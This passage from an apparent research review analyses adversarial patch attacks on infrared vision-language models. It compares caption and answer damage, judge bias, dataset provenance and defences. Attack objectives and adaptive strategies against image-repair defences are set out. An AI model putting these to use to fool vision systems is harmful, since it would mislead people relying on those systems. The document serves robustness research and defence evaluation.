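| LLaVA-1.6 (OpenAI CLIP) | 29.56 | 15.17 | 16.46 | 15.24 | 33.03 | 18.95 |
| OpenFlamingo (OpenAI CLIP) | 50.74 | 14.93 | 20.05 | 19.40 | 24.70 | 40.02 |
| BLIP-2 (OpenAI CLIP) | 67.00 | 10.03 | 13.07 | 17.67 | 16.52 | 16.89 |
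| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP) | 41.65 | 14.46 | 16.06 | 18.40 | 13.07 | 17.88 |
| InstructBLIP (EVA-CLIP) | 52.40 | 7.75 | 15.53 | 19.52 | 7.50 | 19.93 |

(For wrinkles on OpenFlamingo, the paper prints a fall of 50.02, but the two scores it gives, 70.20 and 30.18, differ by 40.02.)

All of these attacks changed what the models wrote. Chen, Dong and colleagues reused the CFGPatch images from the classification test without optimising them again. Caption scores fell by an average of 16 points for infrared images and 13 for visible ones. Clean scores were also lower for infrared images, at 62 to 68 compared with 75 to 86 for visible ones.

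UCGP's search works on image vectors and never uses a label, so its results support the slightly different claim that a patch which disturbs the encoder also damages captions. PRM showed the same for whole-image noise. The three comparison patterns lowered caption scores by 4 to 14 points, and UCGP lowered them more on every model. Hu, Dong and colleagues note that the attacked captions stayed fluent but often changed the subject, the action or the relation between objects.

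QR-STT is the only one of these attacks with a chosen target. Chen and colleagues give examples of captions and answers moving towards that target, and they left it out of their questions to avoid prompting the model to name it. However, they don't report how often the target appears. This can't be worked out from the preservation rate, because "a bright shape beside a road" and "a dog beside a road" both lower that rate.

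AdvICRS, one of the comparison patterns, reached the chosen label for only about 4% of images on OpenAI CLIP, close to what random wrong labels would give. Even so, the four models that use this encoder failed to keep the original meaning in 32% of captions on average, compared with 50% for QR-STT. Most of QR-STT's loss of meaning could therefore occur without any steering towards the target.

The study also gives no preservation rate for unaltered images. In the UCGP study, GPT-5 scored captions of clean infrared images at only 63 to 73 out of 100, so a judge may find fault with a caption even without an attack. To support the claim of targeted transfer, the researchers would have to count how often the target appears in captions of the clean, AdvGrid and QR-STT images. The clean count is needed because some street scenes already contain a car.

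### Results for answers

The answer tests show damage of a similar size. The table uses the same scales as before.

| Model (image encoder) | QR-STT, meaning kept | CFGPatch, visible | Wrinkles, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (OpenAI CLIP) | 45.65 | 12.57 | 23 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (OpenAI CLIP) | 37.27 | 11.63 | 24 |
| OpenFlamingo (OpenAI CLIP) | 47.80 | 12.35 | 31 |
| BLIP-2 (OpenAI CLIP) | 66.17 | 14.30 | 31 |
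| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP) | 35.80 | 16.01 | 26 |
| InstructBLIP (EVA-CLIP) | 41.60 | 11.51 | 27 |

UCGP lowered answer scores by 15.5 to 22.6 points. On infrared images, CFGPatch lowered them by 17.3 points for BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP and by 13.1 for InstructBLIP.

QR-STT's lead over AdvGrid was larger for answers than for captions. Averaged over the six models, 45.7% of answers kept their meaning under QR-STT and 53.5% under AdvGrid, compared with 48.8% and 52.3% of captions. AdvGrid's rate on BLIP-2 with OpenAI CLIP is 67.89% for both captions and answers, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

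InfraQR's answer test is a separate case, because Li and colleagues built new patches for it. Their attacker knows each question $q$ and its reference answer $a^+$. A template turns the question and an answer into a sentence, and the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{qa}}=S\big(x',t(q,a^+)\big)-\max_{a\neq a^+}S\big(x',t(q,a)\big) ,$$

where $t(q,a)$ is the sentence and $S$ its cosine with the image on the surrogate encoder. If the question asks what is standing by the road, the search pushes down the sentence for "person" and pushes up the most competitive wrong answer, perhaps "dog". Where no reliable wrong answers are available, it only lowers the correct one.

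This is the classification attack with the possible answers as labels. The victim models are still unseen, so the test measures transfer from an encoder to a generative model, but not from classification to question answering, because the attacker already optimised for the question.

| Model (image encoder) | Clean answers correct (%) | With InfraQR | Best comparison pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (OpenAI CLIP) | 68.9 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
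| LLaVA-1.6 (OpenAI CLIP) | 65.2 | 48.9 | 55.0 |
| OpenFlamingo (OpenAI CLIP) | 64.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| BLIP-2 (OpenAI CLIP) | 60.8 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP) | 61.1 | 45.8 | 57.9 |
| InstructBLIP (EVA-CLIP) | 63.2 | 46.6 | 58.9 |

The main results come from 236 test questions, so a 16-point drop means about 38 more wrong answers. Li and colleagues attribute InfraQR's lead to the objective that uses the question and answer. If the comparison patterns were made without this objective, the lead is weak evidence about the patch design itself.

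About 40% of the questions in the full set have yes-or-no answers, and a model that ignored the image could get roughly half of those right. A score near 50% therefore reflects less visual understanding than it seems to, and guessing also limits how far an attack can lower the score.

On InstructBLIP, the InfraQR images built for classification lowered the caption score by 7.5 points, about the same as the comparison patterns did. The patches built for questions lowered answer accuracy by 16.6 points, about four times as much as the comparison patterns did. Caption scores and answer accuracy are on different scales, but the contrast suggests that InfraQR affects a text model more when the attacker optimises for what the model will be asked.

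### Whether label success predicts caption damage

If wrong labels and wrong captions have the same cause, patterns that change more labels should damage more captions. The next table compares the two for the four generative models with OpenAI's encoder. Label success is the attack's success rate on OpenAI CLIP, where QR-STT's study counts only the chosen label and the others count any wrong label. Caption damage, averaged over the four models, is the percentage of captions that lost the original meaning in QR-STT's study and the fall in score in the others. The means are calculated from published results.

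| Study | Pattern | Label success (%) | Caption damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-STT | AdvICRS | 4.3 | 32.5 |
| QR-STT | HCB | 10.5 | 39.9 |
| QR-STT | AdvGrid | 14.5 | 47.0 |
| QR-STT | QR-STT | 36.4 | 50.2 |
| InfraQR | HCB | 1.7 | 18.9 |
| InfraQR | AdvGrid | 6.8 | 20.4 |
| InfraQR | AdvIC | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| InfraQR | InfraQR | 98.0 | 24.3 |
| UCGP | AdvGrid | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| UCGP | HCB | 20.3 | 7.5 |
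| UCGP | QR Code | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| UCGP | UCGP | 94.3 | 17.4 |
| CFGPatch, infrared | Unified Patch | 36.5 | 7.1 |
| CFGPatch, infrared | TOUAP | 46.8 | 10.0 |
| CFGPatch, infrared | CFGPatch | 84.5 | 16.2 |

Within each study, the pattern that changed labels most often also damaged captions the most. In its own study, CFGPatch changed 2.3 times as many infrared labels as Unified Patch and did 2.3 times as much damage to captions.

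In the studies of QR-STT and InfraQR, attacks that did much better at classification did little or no more damage to captions. QR-STT reached its target label 2.5 times as often as AdvGrid, but caused only 7% more caption damage. On LLaVA-1.5, the original meaning survived in 51.72% of captions with QR-STT and 55.96% with AdvGrid. InfraQR fooled OpenAI CLIP on 97.97% of images, while AdvIC fooled it on 11.82%, yet LLaVA-1.6's caption score fell by 33.03 points with InfraQR and 33.45 with AdvIC.

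Part of the mismatch for QR-STT arises because its success rate counts only images given the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wanted "dog" and the encoder wrongly chose "car", the attack counts as a failure, but the caption may still be wrong. AdvGrid could have caused many such errors. It would be fairer to compare caption damage with the share of images given any wrong label, which Chen and colleagues don't report. This explanation can't apply to InfraQR, whose success rate already counts any wrong label.

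BLIP-2 allows a closer comparison, because the researchers tested two versions with the same language model and different image encoders.

| Attack | Label success, OpenAI CLIP | BLIP-2 caption damage | Label success, EVA-CLIP | BLIP-2 caption damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-STT | 36.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 58.4 |
| InfraQR | 98.0 | 16.5 | 35.9 | 13.1 |
| UCGP | 94.3 | 17.7 | 48.0 | 18.4 |
| CFGPatch, infrared | 84.5 | 13.1 | 79.8 | 16.1 |
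| Wrinkles, visible | 51 | 16.9 | 32 | 17.9 |

(The row for wrinkles uses the fall in classification accuracy.) In four of the five rows, captions were damaged more with EVA-CLIP, the encoder whose labels were harder to change. Most of the differences are small, but an encoder's resistance to wrong labels doesn't guarantee safer captions. For example, UCGP changed half as many labels on EVA-CLIP as on OpenAI CLIP but did slightly more damage to BLIP-2's captions.

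### Why labels and captions can come apart

The visible pattern itself probably causes much of the damage. In InfraQR's study, OpenAI CLIP labelled 296 of 300 images correctly before the attack, and HCB changed the label on about five of those. Even if the captions for these five and the four CLIP had already mislabelled all scored zero, the average would fall by only three points. It fell by 10 to 30 points, depending on the generative model, so most of the damage must come from images that CLIP still labelled correctly.

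A captioning model describes the whole scene, so it may mention a strange square near the edge or leave out something the square covers. Either change would lower agreement with the clean caption even if the model still identified the main object correctly. Testing a plain grey square in the same place would show how much of the drop in agreement comes from such changes.

The wrinkle study also suggests that the type of distortion matters. On the four models with OpenAI's encoder, the wrinkles that Hu, Sun and colleagues call "random" did 90% as much damage to captions as the "best" wrinkles.

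Relighting and "random" wrinkles lowered OpenAI CLIP's accuracy by similar amounts (42 and 40 points), but wrinkles lowered caption scores more. LLaVA-1.6's caption score fell by 10.5 points with relighting and 17.7 with wrinkles. OpenFlamingo's fell by 16.3 with relighting and 36.6 with wrinkles. Wrinkles may harm captions more because they bend the outlines of everything in the picture.

InfraQR's rule of stopping at the first wrong label offers a further explanation, because a label can flip after a very small movement of the image vector. In the example of the infrared person, "person" leads "dog" by 0.03. If the two label vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, they are 0.63 apart, and the image vector has to turn by only

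$$\frac{0.03}{0.63}\approx 0.05\ \text{radians, or about }3^\circ .$$

The altered vector would still have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the clean one, so a language model could receive almost the same information even though the label would be wrong. Li and colleagues could test this explanation by continuing the search until the wrong label has a clear lead and checking whether the captions get worse. CFGPatch's loss includes a margin for this lead, which may be one reason its label success and caption damage rise together.

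Chance and judge noise could explain the smallest gaps. The 0.42-point difference between InfraQR and AdvIC on LLaVA-1.6 is too small to favour either pattern. A four-point gap between QR-STT and AdvGrid on LLaVA-1.5 could also arise by chance if each rate came from 250 independent captions. Still, QR-STT probably has some advantage over AdvGrid, because it had the lowest preservation rate in all 12 caption and answer tests. Those tests share images and judges, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. Noise can't explain why HCB changed so many captions but so few labels.

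Text models that share an encoder also differ in how much an attack damages their captions. LLaVA-1.6 and the first version of BLIP-2 both use OpenAI's encoder, but under QR-STT they kept the original meaning in 29.56% and 67.00% of captions, respectively. This difference is much larger than the one between QR-STT and AdvGrid on any single model. BLIP-2's connecting network may discard some of the disturbance, since BLIP-2 had the least caption damage of the four models in every study except UCGP's. However, the version of BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP kept the meaning in only 41.65% of captions despite this design.

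LLaVA-1.6 did worst in the QR-STT and InfraQR studies but not in the UCGP and wrinkle attack studies. A model that writes longer captions gives the judge more details to compare with the clean version, so part of its apparent weakness could come from the scoring. Checking only whether each caption names the main object would remove most of this effect.

### Unseen language models with familiar encoders

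Chen and colleagues did not use the generative models in QR-STT's search, and Li and colleagues call their captioning models black-box targets. But in most of these tests, the attacker had already worked with the type of image encoder the target model used, so only the connecting module and the language model were new.

The classifier's encoder and the generative model's encoder may differ slightly because each was adapted to infrared separately. Attacks that work despite these small differences may still fail on an encoder with different base weights.

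The infrared results are therefore most relevant to an attacker who knows which public encoder a product uses. The evidence is weaker for an attacker who has to guess, because UCGP's patches changed far fewer labels on unfamiliar encoders and AirflowAttack hurt scene naming no more than simple turbulence did.

PRM shows that an attack can damage captions from a model whose encoder it was not built on, at least on visible-light images. But it changes the whole image and disturbs every image patch in every layer. On LLaVA, the caption score fell by 47% with the ViT surrogate and 21% with the convolutional one. A direct infrared test would build one set of adversarial patches on OpenCLIP and another on OpenAI CLIP, then show both to LLaVA. The difference in caption damage would measure how much the attacker gains from knowing the encoder.

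## Control conditions, test images and scoring

When a black-box patch fails, either the search was too weak or no patch of that kind works. An attack that uses the model's weights helps tell which, because gradients make the search much stronger. In September 2026, Hu, Lu and colleagues ran such an attack, InfraPatch, on ten models adapted to infrared.

### A white-box attack with one target

InfraPatch replaces about 5% of the image with a square of grey values. It sets these values using the victim model's gradients and builds a new patch for every image, model and task. The target is always "giraffe", which is not among the 30 categories of test images.

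For classifiers, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\ln p_t+(1-S_t)+\max(S_r,0)+p_s ,$$

where $S$ is a label's cosine, $p$ its probability, $t$ the target, $r$ its strongest rival and $s$ the label of the clean image. If the target in the example of the infrared person is "dog", the loss falls from 5.04 on the clean image to 1.72 on the altered one, and the first term accounts for four fifths of that fall. The other terms seem to matter little. The full attack succeeded on 157 of 165 images on OpenAI CLIP, and removing the second, third or fourth term changed this to 153, 159 or 161.

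For captions, the program raises the probability of the phrase "a giraffe". For questions, it raises the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image contains a giraffe. An image counts only if the model did not report a giraffe in the clean version, and classifiers must also have labeled the clean version correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

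| Model | Output | Images counted | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Share of all 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Label | 165 | 157 | 95.15% | 91% to 98% | 52% |
| OpenCLIP | Label | 132 | 132 | 100% | 97% to 100% | 44% |
| Meta-CLIP | Label | 173 | 158 | 91.33% | 86% to 95% | 53% |
| EVA-CLIP | Label | 180 | 167 | 92.78% | 88% to 96% | 56% |
| BLIP-2 | Caption | 300 | 258 | 86.00% | 82% to 89% | 86% |
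| BLIP-2 ViT-L | Caption | 300 | 289 | 96.33% | 94% to 98% | 96% |
| InstructBLIP | Caption | 300 | 262 | 87.33% | 83% to 91% | 87% |
| OpenFlamingo | Short answer | 299 | 283 | 94.65% | 91% to 97% | 94% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes or no | 286 | 286 | 100% | 99% to 100% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Yes or no | 300 | 300 | 100% | 99% to 100% | 100% |

For most of these images, then, some small grey patch makes the model produce the chosen output. If a black-box search over the same kind of patch did badly on the same images, it would be because the search failed to find patches that work. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to QR-STT's 34%, because QR-STT can add only a faint grid, and there may be no grid pattern that works on the remaining images.

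The attacker always had the victim model's weights, so the results provide no evidence about black-box attacks. They also provide no evidence about cross-task transfer, although the paper's title describes the attack as "cross-task". The method works on several tasks, but each patch was made from scratch for a single task. Hu, Lu and colleagues could test transfer by giving LLaVA the 157 images that fooled OpenAI CLIP and prompting it to describe them.

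The perfect scores on LLaVA may overstate the attack's success. The loss rewards only the word "Yes", so a patch may make the model agree with whatever it is asked. Asking whether the same altered images contain an elephant would show whether the patch makes the model detect a giraffe specifically or just answer "Yes".

"Giraffe" may also be an easy target. Hu, Dong and colleagues published examples of their reusable patch in which OpenAI CLIP labelled several people as giraffes or zebras, although the attack did not aim for any particular label. High-contrast patterns may resemble these animals' markings. Repeating InfraPatch with ten different targets would show how much the rate depends on the target.

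### What the grey patches rule out

Hu, Lu and colleagues also tested two kinds of unoptimised grey patch of the same size, one of them in the centre of the image. Neither produced the target, a giraffe, on OpenAI CLIP, BLIP-2 or LLaVA-1.5. Each model was tested on 165 to 300 images, so the true success rate is probably below 1.3% to 2.3%, depending on the model. Covering part of the image is therefore not enough to produce the target.

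The control doesn't measure how often a grey patch causes some other error, so a patch that turned every "person" into "dog" would still score 0%. For an untargeted attack such as InfraQR, the control would have to count every wrong label. Li and colleagues could get this count from the grey squares they already use to choose the patch's position.

Position mattered less than the grey values. With optimised values at a random position, the attack still succeeded on 88.5% of images on OpenAI CLIP, 75.7% on BLIP-2 and 99.9% on LLaVA-1.5. Trying up to five positions raised these rates by 6.7, 10.3 and 0.1 percentage points, partly because it allowed up to 340 gradient steps instead of 300.

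### Where the infrared images come from

Most of the infrared test images began as ordinary photographs.

| Study | Main test images | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| UCGP | 300 images of people | Synthesised from COCO photographs |
| InfraPatch | 300 images in 30 categories | Synthesised from COCO photographs with DiffV2IR |
| InfraQR | 300 images in 30 categories | Infrared-Image-Instruct-12K, very probably synthesised from COCO |
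| QR-STT | 300 images in 30 categories | Not stated |
| AirflowAttack | 9,720 aerial and satellite images | Five collections made up mainly of visible-light images |

DiffV2IR is an image generator that turns a visible-light photograph into an infrared-style picture. It has no temperature data, so it infers warmth from shapes and colours. It can make people bright because people are usually warmer than their surroundings, but a photograph of a parked car rarely shows whether the engine is hot. Hu, Lu and colleagues state that their images are "not sensor measurements".

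Their 300 photographs are the ones Liu, Ruan and colleagues chose for the relighting attack. The four CLIP-style encoders correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the visible-light originals, but the adapted encoders correctly labelled only 44% to 60% of the infrared-style versions. The adaptation or a different list of labels could explain some of the drop, but the drop is so large that converting the photographs to infrared style probably removed or distorted much of what identifies the objects.

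InfraQR's clean images were far easier, with 96% to 98.67% labelled correctly. Li and colleagues had a VLM pick the images that best matched each category, then checked them by hand. This favours images that similar models recognise easily, so part of the difference in clean accuracy between studies comes from how researchers chose the images rather than from the models.

InfraQR takes its images from Infrared-Image-Instruct-12K. Hu, Dong and colleagues describe Infrared-COCO, the collection used in UCGP's main test, as about 17,000 synthesised images with 12,000 matching question-answer pairs. The name and size of InfraQR's dataset fit those pairs, so its images are very probably synthetic too, although the InfraQR paper calls them simply infrared.

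It is unclear whether AirflowAttack's images are really infrared. Su and colleagues drew them from NWPU-Captions, RSICD, RSITMD, RS5M and SkyScript, which consist mainly of ordinary colour images taken from above. They kept an image if its file name or metadata contained a sign of infrared and no sign of colour. They don't name the sensors or wavelengths, and they call the images "infrared-style" in their appendix.

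Even a correct infrared tag would not prove that an image is thermal. Many satellites record near-infrared light, which is mostly reflected sunlight and carries little information about temperature. Thermal satellites are also unlikely to be the main source, because common labels in the test include tennis courts and aeroplanes. The thermal sensors on Landsat 8 and 9 have a resolution of about 100 metres, and a tennis court is 24 metres long. Thermal cameras on aircraft could record such detail, but nothing in the paper indicates that they did.

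Some of the images may be thermal, but the paper doesn't establish that any are. The collections are public, so anyone with the list of files could look for colour versions of the same scenes. Until someone does, AirflowAttack is best read as an attack on grey aerial images. Whether the images are thermal matters much more to its claim that models mistake the pattern for warm air than to its count of changed labels.

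The mix of image collections also affects the results. In a smaller test, the pattern changed an average of 66.9% of labels on SkyScript images and 48.8% on RS5M images. RS5M supplies about four fifths of the larger test set.

### Tests on real thermal images

Of these attacks, UCGP is the only one also tested on images from thermal cameras, in four collections used by Hu, Dong and colleagues. On OpenCLIP, the patch built on synthetic images did less than half as well on all four collections as on synthetic images. A patch built on the real images did 20 to 24 percentage points better on three collections, but worse on the fourth, LSOTB-TIR (18% compared with 24%). The difference between synthetic and real images is therefore a likely cause of the drop, but the patch search also gives uneven results.

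In *IRGPT*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025) argue that models trained on synthetic infrared images miss characteristics of real ones. They assembled more than 260,000 real infrared images with text and trained a model on them. The paper also includes a benchmark of nine question-answering tasks with over 37,000 test samples. Attacking their model would show whether training on real images changes its vulnerability, which attacks on models adapted to synthetic images cannot show.

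*IF-Bench* tests more than 40 models with 680 questions on 499 images from 23 infrared datasets. It measures ordinary understanding, not resistance to attack, but an attack study could use the same images and questions. With 680 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 236 questions in InfraQR's test. Because the images come from many datasets, a result would also be less likely to depend on one camera or type of scene.

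RGB-Th-Bench tests whether models understand paired visible and thermal images together. Attacking both images in each pair would help test whether a lack of texture makes infrared images more vulnerable. Synthetic pairs, in which the infrared image is translated from the visible one, are less suitable because the translation may have made the infrared image harder to recognise.

### Language models as judges

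GPT-5 judged the captions and answers for QR-STT and UCGP, GPT-5.4 those for InfraQR, and GPT-4o mini some of those for AirflowAttack. Hu, Dong and colleagues leave larger-scale human validation and tests of the judge's sensitivity to future work. The other three papers don't report how often the judge agreed with human readers, so the size of the judging error is unknown.

Let $\pi$ be the true share of outputs that keep their meaning. Suppose the judge recognises kept meaning with probability $a$ and lost meaning with probability $b$. The reported share is then

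$$q=a\pi+(1-b)(1-\pi) .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a set of captions that all kept their meaning would score 90%. Anyone who assumed a clean score of 100% would see 10 points of damage without any attack. For two attacks with true shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, however,

$$q_1-q_2=(a+b-1)(\pi_1-\pi_2)=0.8\,(\pi_1-\pi_2) .$$

The same errors make the differences between attacks look smaller than they are. At these error rates, the 4.2-point gap that Chen and colleagues report between QR-STT and AdvGrid for LLaVA-1.5's captions would really be 5.3 points. Judge error is therefore a bigger problem for claims about total damage than for comparisons between attacks, provided that the judge applies the same standard to all outputs. A judge that is harsher on captions that mention a strange pattern, for example, could also change the ranking.

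Total damage is especially uncertain for InfraQR's captions, because Li and colleagues set the clean score at 100. Captioning the clean image again may not reduce this uncertainty, since a model that always picks the most probable next word would write the same caption and score 100 again. A better control would change the image harmlessly, for example by making it slightly brighter, and measure how far the score falls.

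The HCB pattern changed hardly any labels in this study, so its results give a rough idea of what that control might show. It lowered caption scores by 7 to 30 points, and InfraQR lowered them by only 0.6 to 8.7 points more. In UCGP's study, where the judge scored clean and altered outputs separately, HCB lowered caption scores by 4 to 12 points, even though it changed about 20% of the labels on OpenAI CLIP and EVA-CLIP. The studies placed the pattern differently, but fixing the score of clean captions at 100 probably makes InfraQR's damage look larger.

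Su and colleagues introduced a different bias. Their judge scored the clean and altered answers, and they recorded the fall in score. If the altered answer scored higher, they recorded zero. Random errors in the judge's scores then no longer cancel out. If the difference $D$ between two scores varies normally around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average recorded fall is

$$\mathbb E[\max(0,D)]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,\sigma ,$$

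where $\pi$ now has its usual value of 3.14. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a harmless change would appear to cause 8 points of damage. AirflowAttack's average was 18.0. Keeping the negative values would remove this bias.

A short program, instead of a language model, could check the answers to 191 of the 295 questions in InfraQR's full set, because they ask for yes or no or for a number. Comparing the program's results with GPT-5.4's would directly measure GPT-5.4's error rate as a judge. *IF-Bench* combines several judging methods and tests models in two languages, so its scores depend less on a single judge or wording.

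InfraPatch's scoring only checks whether each caption contains the target word or a synonym, so anyone can repeat it exactly. But this rule would also accept "there is no giraffe", and it doesn't test whether the caption still describes the original scene. Reading a sample of the successful captions would show how often these problems occur.

### Sample size and repeated searches

UCGP fooled OpenAI CLIP on 283 of 300 images, or 94.33%. The Wilson method turns such a count into a 95% interval:

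$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of images and $z=1.96$. Here it runs from 91.1% to 96.4%. So with 300 images the second decimal place means nothing, and even the first digit after the 9 is uncertain. Small sets are much worse. UCGP's rate of 14.81% for OpenCLIP on FLIR images fits 4 successes out of 27, which gives an interval from 6% to 32%.

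Researchers could compare attacks more precisely, without collecting more images, by reporting each attack's result on every image, not just its overall success rate. Suppose two attacks are tested on the same 300 images, and only the first succeeds on 20 of them and only the second on 8. Their success rates differ by only 4 percentage points, which would be inconclusive if the attacks had been tested on separate sets of images. But the images on which both succeed or both fail don't show which attack is better. Among the other 28, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if the attacks were equally effective.

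These intervals account only for the choice of images, not for the random start of the search. The random start matters most for a universal patch, because all 300 results depend on one search. A second search could produce a patch that is better or worse on all of them.

Hu, Lu and colleagues measured this variation for part of their attack. They repeated the version with one random position three times, and the standard deviation was 1.6 points on OpenAI CLIP, 0.9 on BLIP-2 and 0.2 on LLaVA-1.5. These values are small because the search uses gradients and builds a separate patch for each image, so variations partly average out. UCGP's search does neither, so its results probably vary more.

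### Comparisons with attacks on detectors

The infrared studies mostly compare their attacks with patterns that earlier researchers designed to hide people from detectors. Hu, Lu and colleagues adapted three of these patterns to produce "giraffe", with about the same area as InfraPatch. The last three columns give success rates in percent.

| Attack | What the search sets | Search limit | OpenAI CLIP, labels | BLIP-2, captions | LLaVA-1.5, answers |
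|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCB | Cells and positions of blocks | 300 candidates | 4.24 | 1.33 | 2.80 |
| AdvIB | 21 numbers for seven blocks | 1,100 candidates | 7.88 | 3.67 | 6.99 |
| AdvIC | 12 numbers for two curves | 500 candidates | 9.70 | 7.00 | 14.69 |
| InfraPatch | Every grey value in the square | 340 gradient steps | 95.15 | 86.00 | 100 |

The limits are not comparable because each gradient step gives InfraPatch a direction for every grey value, while each candidate gives the other attacks only one score. HCB's search also lasted only three rounds. The three older patterns use only one shade each, so they have far fewer ways to imitate an object. The table therefore shows that InfraPatch is much stronger as a complete method, as the paper acknowledges, but not whether the advantage comes from its pattern or its access to gradients.

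To separate the effect of the pattern from that of the search method, researchers could optimize the same grey square with a gradient-free search, or optimize the blocks and curves with gradients through a differentiable renderer. Testing more candidates may not help much on its own, since AdvIC beat AdvIB on all three tasks with fewer than half as many.

Baselines with the same name can also differ in strength between studies. The next table shows how often HCB succeeded against OpenAI CLIP in four studies. The rate for QR-STT's study is the mean over its three targets.

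| Study | Condition for success | HCB's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| InfraQR | Any wrong label | 1.69% |
| InfraPatch | "Giraffe" | 4.24% |
| QR-STT | The chosen one of three targets | 10.45% |
| UCGP | Any wrong label | 20.33% |

HCB did worst in a study that counted any wrong label as a success, although that is the easiest condition to meet. The studies use different images and adapted models, and they also place HCB's pattern differently. InfraQR's study puts it at the edge of the image, while UCGP's puts it on the person, as in the original attack. Because of these differences, InfraQR's 96-point lead over HCB and UCGP's 74-point lead don't show which new attack is stronger.

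Su and colleagues used even weaker baselines for AirflowAttack, comparing it only with unoptimised disturbances generated from one fixed random seed. A simple improvement would be to draw 100 versions of each disturbance and keep the one that changes the most labels on the surrogate model.

Attacks designed for CLIP-style models, such as the universal patches that Huang and colleagues built using up to 64 encoders, would be more useful baselines. Hu, Dong and colleagues argue that such attacks would need separate adaptation for thermal cameras. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a camera test, but it doesn't apply to tests on stored images.

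### Shared authors and replication

Chengyin Hu and Jiahuan Long co-wrote all five papers on QR-STT, UCGP, InfraQR, AirflowAttack and InfraPatch. Hu also co-wrote the original papers on AdvIB, AdvIC and AdvGrid, which should help the researchers implement those older attacks correctly. But the five studies may share code, adapted models or assumptions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies by separate groups.

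OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP were the two easiest encoders to fool, and Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP were the two hardest, in the studies of QR-STT, UCGP, InfraQR and InfraPatch and in the infrared half of CFGPatch's test. Some of the differences are small, but the same split in five studies is unlikely to be chance.

The split could come from the encoders' original training. It could also come from their adaptation to infrared, since the studies that describe this step used similar methods and synthetic images. Another group could test this by adapting the same four encoders to real thermal images and running the attacks again. It could start from the code that Hu, Dong and colleagues have published, and computing power is not a major obstacle. Su and colleagues estimate that all of AirflowAttack's experiments took about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card, most of it spent running the generative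 models.

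## Defence experiments

Developers can defend a vision-language model by repairing the image before it reaches the encoder, training the encoder on attacked images, checking whether several outputs or sensors agree, or restricting what users of the service can ask and see.

| Defence | Where it acts | Attackers it can hinder | Attackers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image repair | Before the encoder | Any, whatever access they had when building the attack | Those who allow for the repair in their search |
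| Training on attacked images | In the encoder's weights | Any, including those with the full weights | Those whose attack differs enough from the training examples |
| Agreement checks | After several outputs | Those who fool only one version of the image or one sensor | Those who fool all of them in the same way |
| Limits on queries and scores | At the interface | Those who search on the victim itself | Those with a surrogate model or a finished universal patch |

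### The UCGP defence test

Hu, Dong and colleagues tested image repair and adversarial training (training on attacked images) as defences against UCGP, their reusable curved-grid patch. The counts in the table are based on an assumed total of 300 images, which is consistent with all five published rates. The intervals use the Wilson method.

| Defence | Patch used | ASR | Successes out of 300 | 95% interval |
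|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94.33% | 283 | 91% to 96% |
| Repair without knowing where the patch is | Original | 45.33% | 136 | 40% to 51% |
| Repair told where the patch is | Original | 24.67% | 74 | 20% to 30% |
| Adversarial training | Original | 15.33% | 46 | 12% to 20% |
| Adversarial training | Optimised again on the trained model | 78.00% | 234 | 73% to 82% |

The repair method comes from work on digital watermarks and is meant to restore the part of the image that the patch altered. Giving it the patch's location cut the number of successful attacks from 136 to 74, but a real system would have to find the patch first.

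*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* pasted random patches onto training images and trained an infrared detector to report "patch" as well as "human". Under the HOTCOLD Block attack, this raised average precision, which measures how well the detector finds people, from 0.36 to 0.76. Average precision also rose slightly on clean images, from 0.92 to 0.94. Training on optimised patches instead took five times as long and gave no better result against HOTCOLD Block (0.74). Nobody has yet combined such a detector with UCGP's repair step.

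For adversarial training, Hu, Dong and colleagues added randomly transformed UCGP patches to training images labelled as people. They updated only the model's low-rank addition. The trained model resisted the original patch on 254 of 300 images. They then searched for a new patch against the trained model, and it regained about four fifths of the attack successes that the training had prevented.

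### Why a test on a known patch overstates protection

Let $A(\theta,\phi)$ be the success rate of patch $\theta$ on model $\phi$. If $\theta_0$ is the patch built for the original model and $\phi'$ is the trained model, then

$$A(\theta_0,\phi')\le\max_{\theta}A(\theta,\phi') .$$

A test on the known patch measures the left side (15.33%), but an attacker who can search again may get close to the maximum on the right side. The 78.00% is a lower estimate of that maximum, because the search tries only a few thousand patches and may miss stronger ones.

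The 15.33% figure still applies to an attacker who made a patch earlier and cannot obtain image vectors from the new model, but not to one with the access that UCGP normally assumes.

The repair results have the same weakness, because Hu, Dong and colleagues re-optimised the patch only for the trained model. An attacker who knew the repair program could run every candidate patch through it before scoring. UCGP's search needs no gradients, so this would work even if the repair program provided no gradients. The 24.67% may therefore rise in an adaptive test, where the attacker takes the defence into account.

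The main text also gives no clean accuracy for the defended models. The training and test images all showed people, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "person" would look more robust. Testing the trained model on clean pictures of dogs and cars would show whether this happened.

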